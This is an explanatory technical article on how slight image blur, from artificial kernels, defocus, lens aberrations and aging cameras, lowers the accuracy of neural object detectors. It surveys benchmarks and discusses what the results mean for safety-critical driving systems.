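# Object Detector Failures Under Slight Image Blur and Their Consequences for Safety-Critical Vision Systems

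## How a detector finds an object and how blur is measured

An object detector is a neural network that finds people, vehicles and other things in a camera image and outputs a box around each one, with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *Putting image manipulations in context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) tested a detector called MS-CNN on sharp photographs and on copies with moderate blur or haze. In the worst cases, the detector found the person in the sharp photograph, but its score for the same person in the altered copy was so low that a cut-off low enough to keep the box would have admitted 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms per image. A car that relies on such boxes to brake for pedestrians may encounter similar cases on the road.

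### From pixels to boxes

*Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (Sayed and Brostow, 2020) uses a standard version of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, as its baseline. Faster R-CNN takes in a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first part of the network, the backbone, slides small filters across that grid. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a small patch, and training on labelled photographs has set the weights so that the sum is large where a useful pattern is present. That pattern may be an edge or a texture in the early layers, and something more like a wheel or a shoulder in the later ones. Each layer outputs a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds numbers describing one patch of the image.

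A component called a feature pyramid then supplies maps at four scales. In the usual design, each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels of the image in the finest map and 32 by 32 in the coarsest. A distant pedestrian 16 pixels wide spans four cells of the finest map but only half a cell of the coarsest, so detecting small objects depends heavily on the fine maps.

A small sub-network then lays thousands of candidate boxes of different shapes over the feature maps, scores each one for whether it contains an object of any kind, and passes on the highest-scoring ones. The last part of the network, the detection head, uses the features inside each remaining box to compute a confidence score for every class and adjust the box's corners to fit the object more tightly.

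One pedestrian may still have a dozen overlapping boxes, with scores from 0.9 down to 0.1. The system first discards every box below a threshold, say 0.5. It then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next-highest remaining box. In a crowd, this can also delete the box of a second person standing close behind the first. Because of the threshold, the braking software receives a pedestrian detection scored 0.51 but not one scored 0.49, which is one way a small loss of image quality can cause a sudden miss.

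Other designs skip some of these steps. YOLO detectors have no separate proposal stage and predict classes and boxes directly from the feature maps. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other, and outputs a short list of boxes that needs no duplicate removal. All of these detectors still score each box, and someone has to choose the score threshold.

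### Misses, false alarms and average precision

To count mistakes, testers need a rule for when a box is good enough. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted box and the hand-labelled box, divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels, the total area is 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. The detection counts as correct under the common requirement of 0.5 but as an error under a stricter one of 0.75.

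An object without any acceptable box is a missed detection, or false negative. A box that matches no object is a false positive. Two ratios follow:

precision = correct boxes / all boxes reported

recall = objects found / all objects present

If ten pedestrians are in view and the detector reports eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6, with four people missed. Lowering the confidence threshold usually finds some of the missed people but also adds false positives. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off. Testers sweep the threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP.

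Published scores are hard to compare without knowing which IoU rule they use. The older Pascal VOC benchmark accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while the COCO benchmark averages the result over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*). Sayed and Brostow's baseline network scores 58.5 under the first rule and 37.0 under the second on the same images.

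AP can also obscure failures that matter for safety, because it covers all thresholds, whereas a vehicle's detector runs at one, and because it pools objects of every size. Jakab, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *SS-SFR*, tested a detector called YOLOF on simulated driving scenes with no added blur and got an mAP of 60.1. The mAP was 90.9 for objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels and 26.2 for those smaller than 32 by 32. If blur made a detector miss half the distant pedestrians, its overall mAP could still look respectable.

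### Blur as a kernel

Blur spreads each point of a sharp image over its neighbours. The pattern formed by a single spread point is called the blur kernel, or point spread function. Applying the kernel across the whole image is called convolution. Each pixel of the blurred image is a weighted average of the sharp pixels around it, with weights given by the kernel. The weights add up to 1, so overall brightness stays the same. Most laboratory tests use one of three kernels.

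| Kernel | Weight x pixels across and y pixels down from the centre | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation s | exp(−(x² + y²)/2s²) / (2πs²) | general softness |
| Disk, radius r | 1/(πr²) where x² + y² ≤ r², otherwise 0 | a lens out of focus |
| Straight motion, length L | 1/L along a line of L pixels, otherwise 0 | movement during the exposure |

Different kinds of blur spread the value of a single white pixel, here 100 on a black background, in different patterns. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation (s) of 1 pixel leaves about 16 in the centre, 10 in each of the four pixels beside it and 6 in each of the four diagonal pixels. A disk blur of radius 2 pixels leaves roughly 8 in each of 13 pixels. Straight motion blur over 5 pixels leaves 20 in each of 5 pixels in a row.

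A Gaussian never reaches zero, so software has to cut it off. Jakab, Braun and colleagues used a square 6s + 1 pixels wide (7 pixels for s = 1, 13 for s = 2). Camera shake seldom follows a straight line. Sayed and Brostow generated their motion kernels by simulating a camera's path with random accelerations and occasional jerks. The kernels ranged from erratic scribbles to nearly straight streaks.

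### Contrast, MTF and MTF50

Researchers who add blur on purpose know the width of the kernel, but the blur of a real camera has to be measured. The standard measure is the modulation transfer function (MTF), which is based on the contrast of a pattern of light and dark stripes, defined as (brightest − darkest) / (brightest + darkest). The MTF at a given fineness of stripe is the contrast in the image relative to the contrast of very broad stripes, so it starts at 1 and normally falls as the stripes get finer. Fineness is a frequency in cycles per pixel, where one cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe. The finest pattern a pixel grid can represent has one cycle every two pixels, or 0.5 cycles per pixel, which is called the Nyquist limit.

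MTF50 is the frequency at which half the contrast remains. *Sharpness*, a guide from Imatest, which sells image-testing software, recommends it because detail at that level is still quite visible, most cameras' response falls off steeply nearby, and it tracks perceived sharpness well. A known weakness is that software sharpening raises MTF50, even when the sharpening is strong enough to create halos around edges. To measure MTF50, testers photograph a slightly tilted black-and-white edge. Software averages the brightness profile across the edge, takes its derivative to get the spread of a thin line, and computes the Fourier transform of the result. Imatest has checked this method against direct measurements on stripes.

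For Gaussian blur the MTF has a simple formula. Start with stripes of brightness 1 + c·cos(2πfx), where f is the frequency and c the contrast. Convolution leaves the constant 1 alone, because the weights add up to 1. It turns the cosine into the same cosine multiplied by a single number, the average of cos(2πfu) over all offsets u, weighted by the kernel. (The matching sine terms cancel, because the kernel is symmetric.) That average is the Fourier transform of the Gaussian, which is itself a Gaussian:

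MTF(f) = exp(−2π²s²f²)

Setting this to one half gives 2π²s²f² = ln 2, and therefore

MTF50 = √(ln 2 / 2) / (πs) ≈ 0.187 / s cycles per pixel.

With s = 1, the MTF50 is 0.187 cycles per pixel, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats about every 5.3 pixels. With s = 2, it is 0.094, or a repeat every 10.7 pixels. Because s is squared in the exponent, detail that keeps half its contrast at s = 1 keeps only a sixteenth at s = 2.

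A disk kernel has an MTF50 of about 0.353/r and removes all contrast at 0.61/r. A straight-motion kernel has an MTF50 of 0.603/L and removes all contrast at 1/L, but these figures apply only to stripes at right angles to the movement. Stripes parallel to the movement lose no contrast, so no single sharpness figure describes a motion-blurred image.

The formula describes only the added blur, but every camera image is already slightly blurred. The MTFs of successive stages multiply, so for Gaussians the squares of the standard deviations add. Measurements in Imatest's *Correlating measurement with appearance* are consistent with this. Its reference edge had an MTF50 of 0.314, equivalent to s ≈ 0.6, and after a Gaussian blur of radius 2 the MTF50 was 0.090. If the radius is the standard deviation, the combined s is √(2² + 0.6²) ≈ 2.09, which gives a predicted MTF50 of 0.090, the same as the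 measured value.

Measurements taken from ordinary scenes can be wrong, though. Jakab and colleagues measured 0.160, 0.120 and 0.119 for s = 1, 2 and 3 in their simulated street images. The last two values are too high, because the kernel alone limits them to 0.094 and 0.062. The reading also barely fell between s = 2 and s = 3, although the wider blur should have lowered it. The error probably comes from the method used to pick edges out of the scenes. They cite an Imatest value of 0.117 as agreeing with theirs, but Imatest's table lists that value for an image blurred at radius 2 and then sharpened.

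Nor does MTF50 settle how well a detector will do. The detectors in the same study lost less than 2 percent of their mAP across all three blurs, but the researchers had trained each one on images with the blur it would face. Geever, Brophy and colleagues (2026), in *Information Capacity as a Predictor of Perception Performance*, degraded a simulated chart of people and cars and asked how much each quality measure reveals about a detector's accuracy. MTF50 carried 0.49 bits of information about it, against 1.66 bits for Shannon information capacity, a measure that also takes in noise and contrast. The gap probably flatters the newer measure somewhat. Their tests varied contrast as well as blur, and MTF50 divides overall contrast out by definition. (One of the paper's authors works at Imatest, which promotes information capacity.)

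### Three meanings of "slight blur"

Researchers call blur slight for at least three different reasons.

Blur can be called slight if people cannot see it. Watson and Ahumada, in *Blur Clarified*, reviewed eight studies in which observers tried to tell a sharp edge from a blurred one. In all but one study, which found much lower values, people began to notice the blur at a Gaussian standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 1 arcminute (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree of visual angle). This threshold rises when the edge has little contrast. It also varies between observers, and the healthy older participants in *Effects of glaucoma on detection and discrimination of image blur* needed about 1.5 arcminutes even at high contrast.

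The number of pixels an angle covers depends on pixel size and viewing distance. On a monitor with 0.27-millimetre pixels, viewed from 60 centimetres, one pixel spans about 1.5 arcminutes, so blur becomes visible somewhere between s = 0.3 and s = 0.65. From 1.5 metres, the range is about 0.65 to 1.6. An image with s = 1 can therefore look soft to someone at the desk and sharp to someone across the room, although the detector receives the same pixel values.

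Slight blur can also mean blur that is visible but does not harm human recognition, which covers a much wider range. Atchison, Guo and colleagues (2009), in *Blur limits for defocus, astigmatism and trefoil*, had six people judge black letters through increasing defocus, measured in dioptres, the unit of spectacle lenses. The participants noticed blur at 0.18 dioptres for the smallest letters and found it objectionable only at 1.01 for the largest. "Objectionable" is a judgement about comfort, and people can often recognize things through blur that they dislike. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base reliability requirements on this second meaning, taking human performance as the standard that a vision component has to meet.

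In the third sense, blur is slight if it falls within a camera's production tolerance, regardless of how it looks to a person. Focus varies between camera modules, and manufacturers accept those that meet a fixed limit, often an MTF value. In *SOLAS 1.1*, Jakab, Herrera Vazquez and colleagues (2026) simulated nine focus settings across the range that production allows. The detector Align DETR remained accurate with focus errors of up to 20 micrometres, but its accuracy fell as the error grew, and at 100 micrometres a different detector performed better. For a lens at f/2 with 3-micrometre pixels (values chosen here for illustration), simple geometry shows that a 20-micrometre error spreads a point of light into a disk about 3 pixels across, giving an MTF50 near 0.21. Imatest calls an image with an MTF50 of 0.219 slightly blurred. A 100-micrometre error produces a disk 17 pixels across and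 an MTF50 near 0.04, less than half that of the image Imatest calls "really fuzzy".

A detector that passes a test with blur too slight to see may still fail in a camera that passed inspection. *The Differentiable Lens* (2022) reports that random manufacturing errors in the curvature, thickness and glass of simulated lenses barely reduced a detector's performance. That analysis did not vary the distance between lens and sensor, which sets the focus, so it does not show that focus errors are harmless. Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, found that lens blur disproportionately affects the detection of small objects, so a blur that is harmless for a car at 20 metres may impair detection of a pedestrian at 80 metres.

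Even a single paper can use more than one meaning of slight blur. In their abstract, Pezzementi and colleagues describe catastrophic drops in performance after "barely perceptible changes", but the people missed in their worst images stood behind blur or haze that they call moderate. Those images are evidence about visible degradation, and they don't establish whether a detector would have missed the same people if its camera had been within production tolerance.

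## Detection tests with artificially blurred images

Researchers usually test how blur affects a detector by running it on photographs in which people have already labelled every object, and then on blurred copies of the same photographs. Blurring doesn't move the objects, so the original labels still apply and any change in the results comes from the blur. Two studies from 2018 and 2019 established the pattern for these tests. Their detectors are now dated and their results don't describe current ones, but later tests still use the 2019 study's images and severity scale.

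### The price of keeping one person in view

*Putting image manipulations in context*, the 2018 study from Carnegie Mellon University, covers several person detectors that were then state of the art. One of them, MS-CNN, takes its candidate boxes from several layers of the network to cope with people of different sizes. The team altered photographs using both standard alterations, such as Gaussian blur, which need only the photograph, and contextual ones, which also need the distance to each point in the scene. The team took these distances from stereo images, which are captured by two cameras side by side. A near object shifts more between the two images than a far one, so the size of the shift gives the distance.

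Defocus blur depends on an object's distance because a lens focuses on one distance at a time. In the simplest lens model, a point at distance d spreads into a disk whose width is proportional to |1/d − 1/D|, where D is the distance in focus. For example, a camera might have 3-micrometre pixels and a 6-millimetre lens at f/2, focused at 10 metres. It would spread each point on a person 2 metres away into a disk 2.4 pixels wide, and each point on a person 40 metres away into a disk less than half a pixel wide. A Gaussian blur applied to the whole picture would soften both people equally.

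Haze depends on distance too. The usual formula is

hazy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × haze colour, where t = exp(−βd)

and β describes how thick the haze is. With β = 0.02 per metre, a person 10 metres away keeps 82 percent of their contrast with the background, and a person 50 metres away keeps 37 percent. In this model haze makes edges fainter but leaves them sharp.

To measure the effect of blur, the team calculated how many false positives per image a user would have to accept for the detector to still report a given person. They set the detection threshold to the score of that person's box and counted the false positives that scored at least as high. For example, the box might score 0.9 in the sharp photograph, a score that only one false positive per 10,000 images reaches. If blur then cuts the score to 0.2, and the detector produces a false positive in every tenth image at that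 threshold, the false positive rate needed to detect this person has risen a thousandfold. A car that processes ten images a second would then get a false positive every second instead of every 17 minutes. No designer would accept that rate, so in practice the threshold stays high and the system misses the person. False positives per image can also be compared across detectors, whereas a score of 0.6 can mean very different things in two networks.

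The thousandfold to hundred-thousandfold rises described earlier for MS-CNN come from images that the team chose because they had changed the most. These images show how completely a detection can fail, but not how often. A page of them could come from a detector that loses one person in ten this way or one in ten thousand. The abstract likewise describes "cases" of catastrophic loss and gives no average.

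In some cases the team could predict a detector's response to the contextual alterations without the stereo data. This is useful because most collections of labelled photographs have no depth information. A developer using such a collection may be able to partly assess how a detector handles defocus by testing it with plain blur.

One reason to publish the extreme results is that road testing can miss most kinds of rare failure. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides by one of the study's authors for a NASA workshop, gives the example of a self-driving car that meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a billion miles of test driving will reveal every kind about ten times, and engineers can fix them. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same driving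 reveals about 1 percent of them, and fixing those lengthens the average interval between surprises to only 1.01 million miles. Artificial blur provokes some of these failures without any driving, but, as Koopman remarks about simulation, it tests only what someone has thought of.

### Fifteen corruptions at five levels

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues tested object detectors on 15 kinds of image corruption and averaged the results. The corruptions came from an earlier test of image classifiers. Four were blurs (defocus, motion, zoom, and a "glass" blur that imitates frosted glass), and the rest were noise, weather, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. The researchers applied each corruption at five levels of severity, producing 75 versions of every test photograph. The photographs came from two general collections, Pascal VOC and COCO, and from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.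 The corrupted sets are called Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. Developers were not supposed to train on any of the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark tests how well a detector handles kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

The headline figures are

mean performance under corruption = average of the score over all 15 corruptions and 5 levels

relative performance = mean performance under corruption / performance on clean images

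For Faster R-CNN they came out as follows.

| Test images | Clean score | Mean score under corruption | Retained | Retained after training with repainted copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% | 70% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% | 59% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% | 47% |

The other detectors in the study did about as well, apart from one with a stronger backbone and extra training data, which retained 65 percent on COCO. Michaelis and colleagues summarized the results as a fall to 30–60 percent of the original performance. This often-quoted range is a poor guide to the effect of slight blur, because it averages blur with snow and noise, and defocus and motion blur at the mildest level account for only two of the 75 versions. The researchers published the results for each type of blur as curves without numbers, so readers must estimate the loss at the mildest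 levels by eye.

Detection performance fell most on Cityscapes, which the researchers note contains many small objects. Pascal VOC's looser IoU rule may explain part of the gap between it and the other two datasets. COCO and Cityscapes use the same IoU rule, so it can't explain the gap between them.

When the researchers gave Faster R-CNN a more powerful backbone, most corruptions other than blur lowered its score by the same number of points as before, so it kept its full lead over the weaker version on those images. Its lead was smaller on blurred images.

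The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a copy of each training photograph repainted with the textures of a randomly chosen painting, which pushes the network to rely on shape. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than two points. Training on the repainted copies alone raised the retained share on COCO even further, to 66 percent, but only because the detector's score on clean images had dropped to 21.5. Its score on damaged images was worse (14.1 against 18.2). A poor detector can therefore have a high retained share, and the same caution applies to the newer results below.

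Michaelis and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark reflected real conditions. The training that helped with artificially degraded images also helped with real snow, real darkness and simulated fog. At β = 0.02 in the haze formula, the fog had cut the standard detector to 51 percent of its clean score. They did not run this check with real blur.

### Newer detectors under mild and strong blur

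Recent YOLO versions are much more accurate than those from 2019, and newer open-vocabulary detectors take the names of the objects to look for as text, so they don't depend on a fixed list of classes.

Recent results under mild blur are fairly reassuring. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) compares several YOLO versions, and those fine-tuned on COCO did best under brightness changes and mild blur. Strong blur and noise hurt their performance more. Versions fine-tuned on pictures of tools performed better under blur, apparently because a tool's structure and colour remain visible.

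Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, found that six open-vocabulary detectors tolerated lost detail similarly well. They shrank each image and enlarged it again, which removes fine detail much as blur does. Each level halved the width and height of the shrunken image once more. Accuracy began to fall noticeably only around the third level, where the shrunken image has 1/64 of the original pixels. The detectors that Jakab and colleagues trained on blurred driving scenes, described earlier, lost almost no accuracy.

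These figures are averages, and the loss is larger for some objects than for others. In the same shrinking test, Pathak and colleagues found that detectors kept much more of their accuracy on objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels than on those smaller than 32 by 32. The loss was small for images with one or two objects, grew once an image held more than three, and levelled off at about ten. Crowded images also tend to contain smaller objects, so the two effects probably overlap. A test set with few small objects can therefore understate the loss on the road. On the ODinW-13 collection, where only about 10 percent of objects are very small, the detectors retained about 60 percent of their accuracy, nearly twice the share they retained on COCO, where about 42 percent of objects are very small.

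Strong blur still greatly reduces the accuracy of every type of detector. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance footage, includes motion blur at five levels. The mAP of RTMDet, a fast modern detector, was about a third as high at level 5 as at level 1, and Deformable DETR also lost about two-thirds of its performance at level 5. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the performance of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer RT-DETR declined steadily and in similar ways as a mixture of corruptions grew stronger.

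Three other studies report one score for sharp images and one for each kind of blur. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) tests YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, on COCO. *WiSE-OD* (2025) uses infrared images, and *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (2025) uses underwater images.

| Detector | Blur | Sharp | Blurred | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World, COCO | defocus | 51.9 | 22.6 | 44% |
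| YOLO-World, COCO | motion | 51.9 | 13.4 | 26% |
| Infrared detector, fine-tuned | defocus | 77.6 | 52.5 | 68% |
| Infrared detector, fine-tuned | motion | 77.6 | 51.7 | 67% |
| YOLOv12m, underwater | simulated blur | 77.0 | 55.7 | 72% |

This table does not support a ranking of the detectors, because the images and probably the strength of the blur differ between studies. Comparisons within one study are safer. For instance, before fine-tuning on infrared images, the infrared detector scored 65.5 on sharp images and only 25.3 under defocus, so fine-tuning helped a great deal, and more on blurred images than on sharp ones.

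*Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) reports "remarkable robustness" for the open-vocabulary detectors Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and GLIP across 15 corruptions at five severity levels. The YOLO-World scores in *VLOD-TTA* are hard to reconcile with this. They average 20 over the 15 corruptions, or 39 percent of the clean score, and only 13 over the four blurs. Fog and brightness changes, which leave edges in place, lower the score only slightly, to 45.9 and 47.3. The claim of robustness probably holds best as a comparison between detectors, and a detector with a good overall average can still do poorly on blur.

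Open-vocabulary detectors differ widely in how well they handle blur. In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024), Grounding DINO often did best under blur, and OWL-ViT generally did worse. Pathak and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the backbone. Under motion blur on COCO, the correlation between model size and the share of accuracy retained was 0.77. In their shrinking test, the largest YOLO-World model fell from 47.5 to 12.6, whereas a version of GLEE with a large transformer backbone fell only from 61.7 to 51.8. A developer who chooses a small, fast network for a car's computer may be giving up some robustness to blur.

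### One level, several blurs

A claim that a detector "tolerates blur up to level 3" sounds precise, but its meaning depends on the software that made the blur. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level actually changes COCO images in several sets of corruptions. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the altered image with the original pixel by pixel:

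PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference), in decibels

A higher value means a smaller change. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255, the root-mean-square difference is about 4 at 35.6 decibels and about 11 at 27.5 decibels. The table compares the corruptions derived from the classifier benchmark, which Michaelis and colleagues also used, with a set designed for research on how people judge picture quality.

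| Level | Gaussian blur, corruption benchmark | Gaussian blur, picture-quality set | Motion blur, corruption benchmark | Motion blur, picture-quality set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | unchanged | 23.8 | unchanged |
| 2 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 21.8 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 27.4 | 20.2 | 27.7 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 19.1 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 18.5 | 23.8 |

Level 1 Gaussian blur in the first set matches level 3 in the second. The mismatch is larger for motion blur, where the mildest level of the first set changes the pixels as much as the strongest level of the second. By LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to imitate human judgements of similarity, the strongest level of the second set is instead closer to level 2 of the first. A detector could therefore pass all five levels of the second set and fail level 1 of the first without contradiction.

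Levels also don't match across blur types within a single set. In the corruption benchmark, defocus at level 1 measures 24.6 decibels, about the same as Gaussian blur at level 2. The mildest defocus in the most widely used benchmark is therefore a fairly strong alteration, and developers can learn little from it about blur that a person would hardly notice.

Some of Becker and colleagues' image-quality measurements look wrong. The lightest JPEG compression is listed at about 5 decibels, which would mean a severely degraded image, and several other corruptions appear to have no effect at any level. But the blur values fall steadily from level to level, and for Gaussian blur, LPIPS supports the match between level 1 and level 3, so the main finding still seems sound.

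PSNR can compare two versions of Gaussian blur on one scale, but it is a poor predictor of how much different kinds of corruption will reduce a detector's accuracy. Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions that changed the pixels more tended, if anything, to hurt Faster R-CNN less. Fog changes the whole image but preserves local structure, whereas scattered bright and dark pixels change little of the image but greatly reduce accuracy. Becker and colleagues therefore present their figures as descriptions of the image and don't claim that they predict accuracy. The figures also don't show how far out of focus a real lens would have to be to produce the same image.

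Resizing an image also changes the width of its blur in pixels. If a kernel with a standard deviation of 2 pixels is applied to an image 1,280 pixels wide, the blur has a standard deviation of 1 pixel after the software shrinks the image to a width of 640. A test report should therefore state the kernel, its width in pixels and the size of the image that the detector receives.

### People whom an average can hide

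Even when the blur is fully specified, average precision can fail to reflect the failure that matters most to a pedestrian, which is going undetected. The metric uses confidence scores only to rank the boxes. If blur multiplied every score by 0.6, including those of false alarms, the ranking and the average precision would not change. But a system with a threshold of 0.5 would drop a pedestrian whose score fell from 0.8 to 0.48. Becker and colleagues kept every box that scored above 0.001, which is suitable for calculating average precision, but a braking system could not work with a threshold that low.

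Averaging over classes hides further failures. COCO has 80 classes, and each counts equally towards mAP. If blur lowered average precision for people by 40 points and left the other 79 classes unchanged, mAP would fall by only half a point. New detections can also offset lost ones. If, among 1,000 people, blur made the detector miss 50 it had found and pushed 40 others over the threshold, recall would drop by only one percentage point.

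The false-alarm measure of 2018 avoids these problems by following each person from the sharp image to the blurred one. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, take a related approach without fixed levels. For each image, they raise the intensity of a condition such as fog in small steps until the detector either assigns a different class or draws a box that no longer overlaps the original one enough. The result for that image is the intensity at which this happens, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Faster R-CNN, the older design, tolerated higher intensities, averaging 71.9 percent compared with about 43 percent for the YOLO models.

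Pettersen and Zhu tested weather and lighting, but their method would also work for blur. A tester would widen the blur kernel until a particular person's box disappeared, then record the width. For safety, the full list of widths would be more useful than the mean, because the mean can be high even if the detector loses a few people at very slight blur. The tester would also need to start from hand-made labels, because Pettersen and Zhu compare the detector with its own output on the clear image, which leaves out anyone it missed there.

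## Blur from lenses, windshields and aging cameras

Most tests with artificial blur soften the whole image equally. In a real car camera, blur varies between the centre and the edge of the picture and from one camera to the next, and it can change with the weather and as the camera ages.

### How a fixed camera loses focus

Most driving cameras have no autofocus. The manufacturer sets the distance between lens and sensor once, typically by moving the lens until a test chart looks sharp, and then fixes the lens in place, often with glue.

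One setting can serve for almost the whole road. In the simplest lens model, light from a very distant object comes to a point one focal length (f) behind the lens. Light from an object at distance d comes to a point slightly farther back, by about f²/d. With a 6-millimetre lens, the difference between a car 10 metres away and the horizon is only 3.6 micrometres. But if the sensor is in the wrong place, each point of light spreads into a disk:

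disk diameter = focus error / f-number

At f/2, an error of 20 micrometres therefore gives the 3-pixel disk described earlier. If the sensor is that much too far from the lens, objects 1.8 metres away are in focus and everything farther away is blurred. If it is too close by the same amount, nothing is in focus at any distance.

Errors of this size have several causes. Some errors are present from the start because manufacturers accept modules within a tolerance. Heat adds more, since a 10-millimetre aluminium spacer grows by about 14 micrometres when it warms by 60 degrees Celsius, and many plastics expand about three times as much. Designers can combine materials so that part of the movement cancels out. Over the years, glue can also shrink, swell or creep, which moves the lens.

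Even with a perfectly positioned sensor, some parts of the picture are sharper than others. A simple lens focuses a flat scene onto a curved surface (field curvature), but the sensor is flat, so if the centre is in focus, the edges are slightly blurred. Moving the sensor can sharpen the edges, but this blurs the centre. Lenses also focus different colours at slightly different depths (chromatic aberration). Away from the centre, they focus lines in one direction at a different depth from lines at right angles to them (astigmatism).

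Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAS*, traced light through a simulated two-element lens and applied the resulting blur to two computer-generated fisheye images. The MTF50, the level of detail at which half the contrast remains, did not change in the centre. From about 0.2 cycles per pixel elsewhere, it fell by 0.057 in the middle zone and by 0.086 at the edge. The exact figures are a poor guide to real cars, because the simulated lens covered only 4 degrees and was not the fisheye lens that had shaped the images. But a camera that passes a sharpness check at the centre of its picture could still be soft at the edges, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb may appear.

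### What a focus error costs

Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing an aging car camera in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*. They rebuilt a modern automotive camera so that they could shift the sensor relative to the lens. They then moved it in steps from 100 metres to 2 metres away from a static scene with people, bicycles and cars, and recorded it at nine focus settings between +30 and −50 micrometres at each stop. People labelled the objects in the sharp frames, and the team compared the output of several ready-made detectors with those labels.

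Blur made the detectors miss objects but seldom caused false alarms, and precision stayed close to 1 for several of them. Both large and small detectors worked well despite defocus at distances up to 40 metres. At 60 metres they were acceptable only when the defocus was low, and beyond that they found fewer than half of the objects. At 100 metres they found one object or none.

Distance itself probably explains much of the failure at 100 metres. The effect of focus is easier to see at 60 metres, where the outcome depended on the focus setting. The distances are rough because the experiment used a single scene with few objects, and they would be greater for a camera with a longer lens. The experiment also doesn't show how long aging would take to shift a sensor by 50 micrometres, since the researchers moved the sensor themselves.

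*Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, a 2024 study by Molloy and colleagues, tested six detectors at several levels of lens defocus. The team built a collection of raw images (sensor data before the camera's own processing) of pedestrians and cars at up to 100 metres, and used it to look for the minimum sharpness that detection requires at each distance. Field curvature, chromatic aberration and astigmatism made the answer more complicated than earlier work had suggested. Blur impaired detection of small objects most, and the six detectors differed in how much blur they tolerated, so a sharpness limit that is safe for one detector may be too loose for another.

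Researchers can test many more focus settings in simulation. In *SOLAS 1.1*, Jakab and colleagues simulated two lenses, with fields of view of 100 and 150 degrees, at the nine settings within production tolerance mentioned earlier. They applied the blur to test images from four driving collections, two photographed and two computer-generated. The detectors had trained on images without the added defocus. A developer might similarly train on pictures from one well-focused camera and then sell thousands of cars whose cameras vary in focus. Align DETR was the most accurate detector on sharp images and coped well with small focus errors, but at 100 micrometres of defocus YOLOv11x beat it by 1.5 to 12.2 points of mAP, depending on the collection. A developer who chose a detector by its score on sharp images would therefore have picked a less accurate one for the worst-focused cameras.

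Müller, Brummel and Braun, in *Spatial recall index for machine learning algorithms* (2021), examined where in the image the losses occur. They simulated a three-element lens at f/2.8 and applied its blur to 5,258 daytime driving photographs containing about 58,000 cars. The detector, Mask R-CNN, was trained on ordinary COCO photographs. The table gives the detector's average precision for medium-sized cars (32 by 32 to 96 by 96 pixels) as the focus moved in either direction. It scored 90.7 on the original photographs.

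| Focus offset, in wavelengths of light | AP, positive offset | AP, negative offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lens at its normal position) | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| 0.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| 0.75 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| 1.25 | 85.4 | 83.8 |

For this lens, an offset of 0.5 wavelengths corresponds to a sensor shift of about 34 micrometres by the usual optical formula, and 1.25 wavelengths to about 86 micrometres. The smaller shift causes a loss of less than a point, which fits the results in *SOLAS 1.1*. The loss was larger for cars of all sizes together, at 2.8 points with the lens at its normal position and about 11 points at either extreme.

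Positive and negative focus offsets have different effects because of field curvature. In the sample pictures, a car's rear light near the centre was blurriest at the largest positive offset, but a person near the edge looked sharper than at the normal focus position. At the largest negative offset, the detector's recall for medium-sized cars fell by 8.2 points on average and by considerably more towards the edge. Müller and colleagues note that distant cars appear mostly near the centre of the picture. Two cameras with equal and opposite focus errors could therefore pass the same test but have different weaknesses on the road, one with distant traffic and the other with people approaching from the side. Brummel (2021) used the same approach in a thesis and found that pedestrian detection also depended on image quality.

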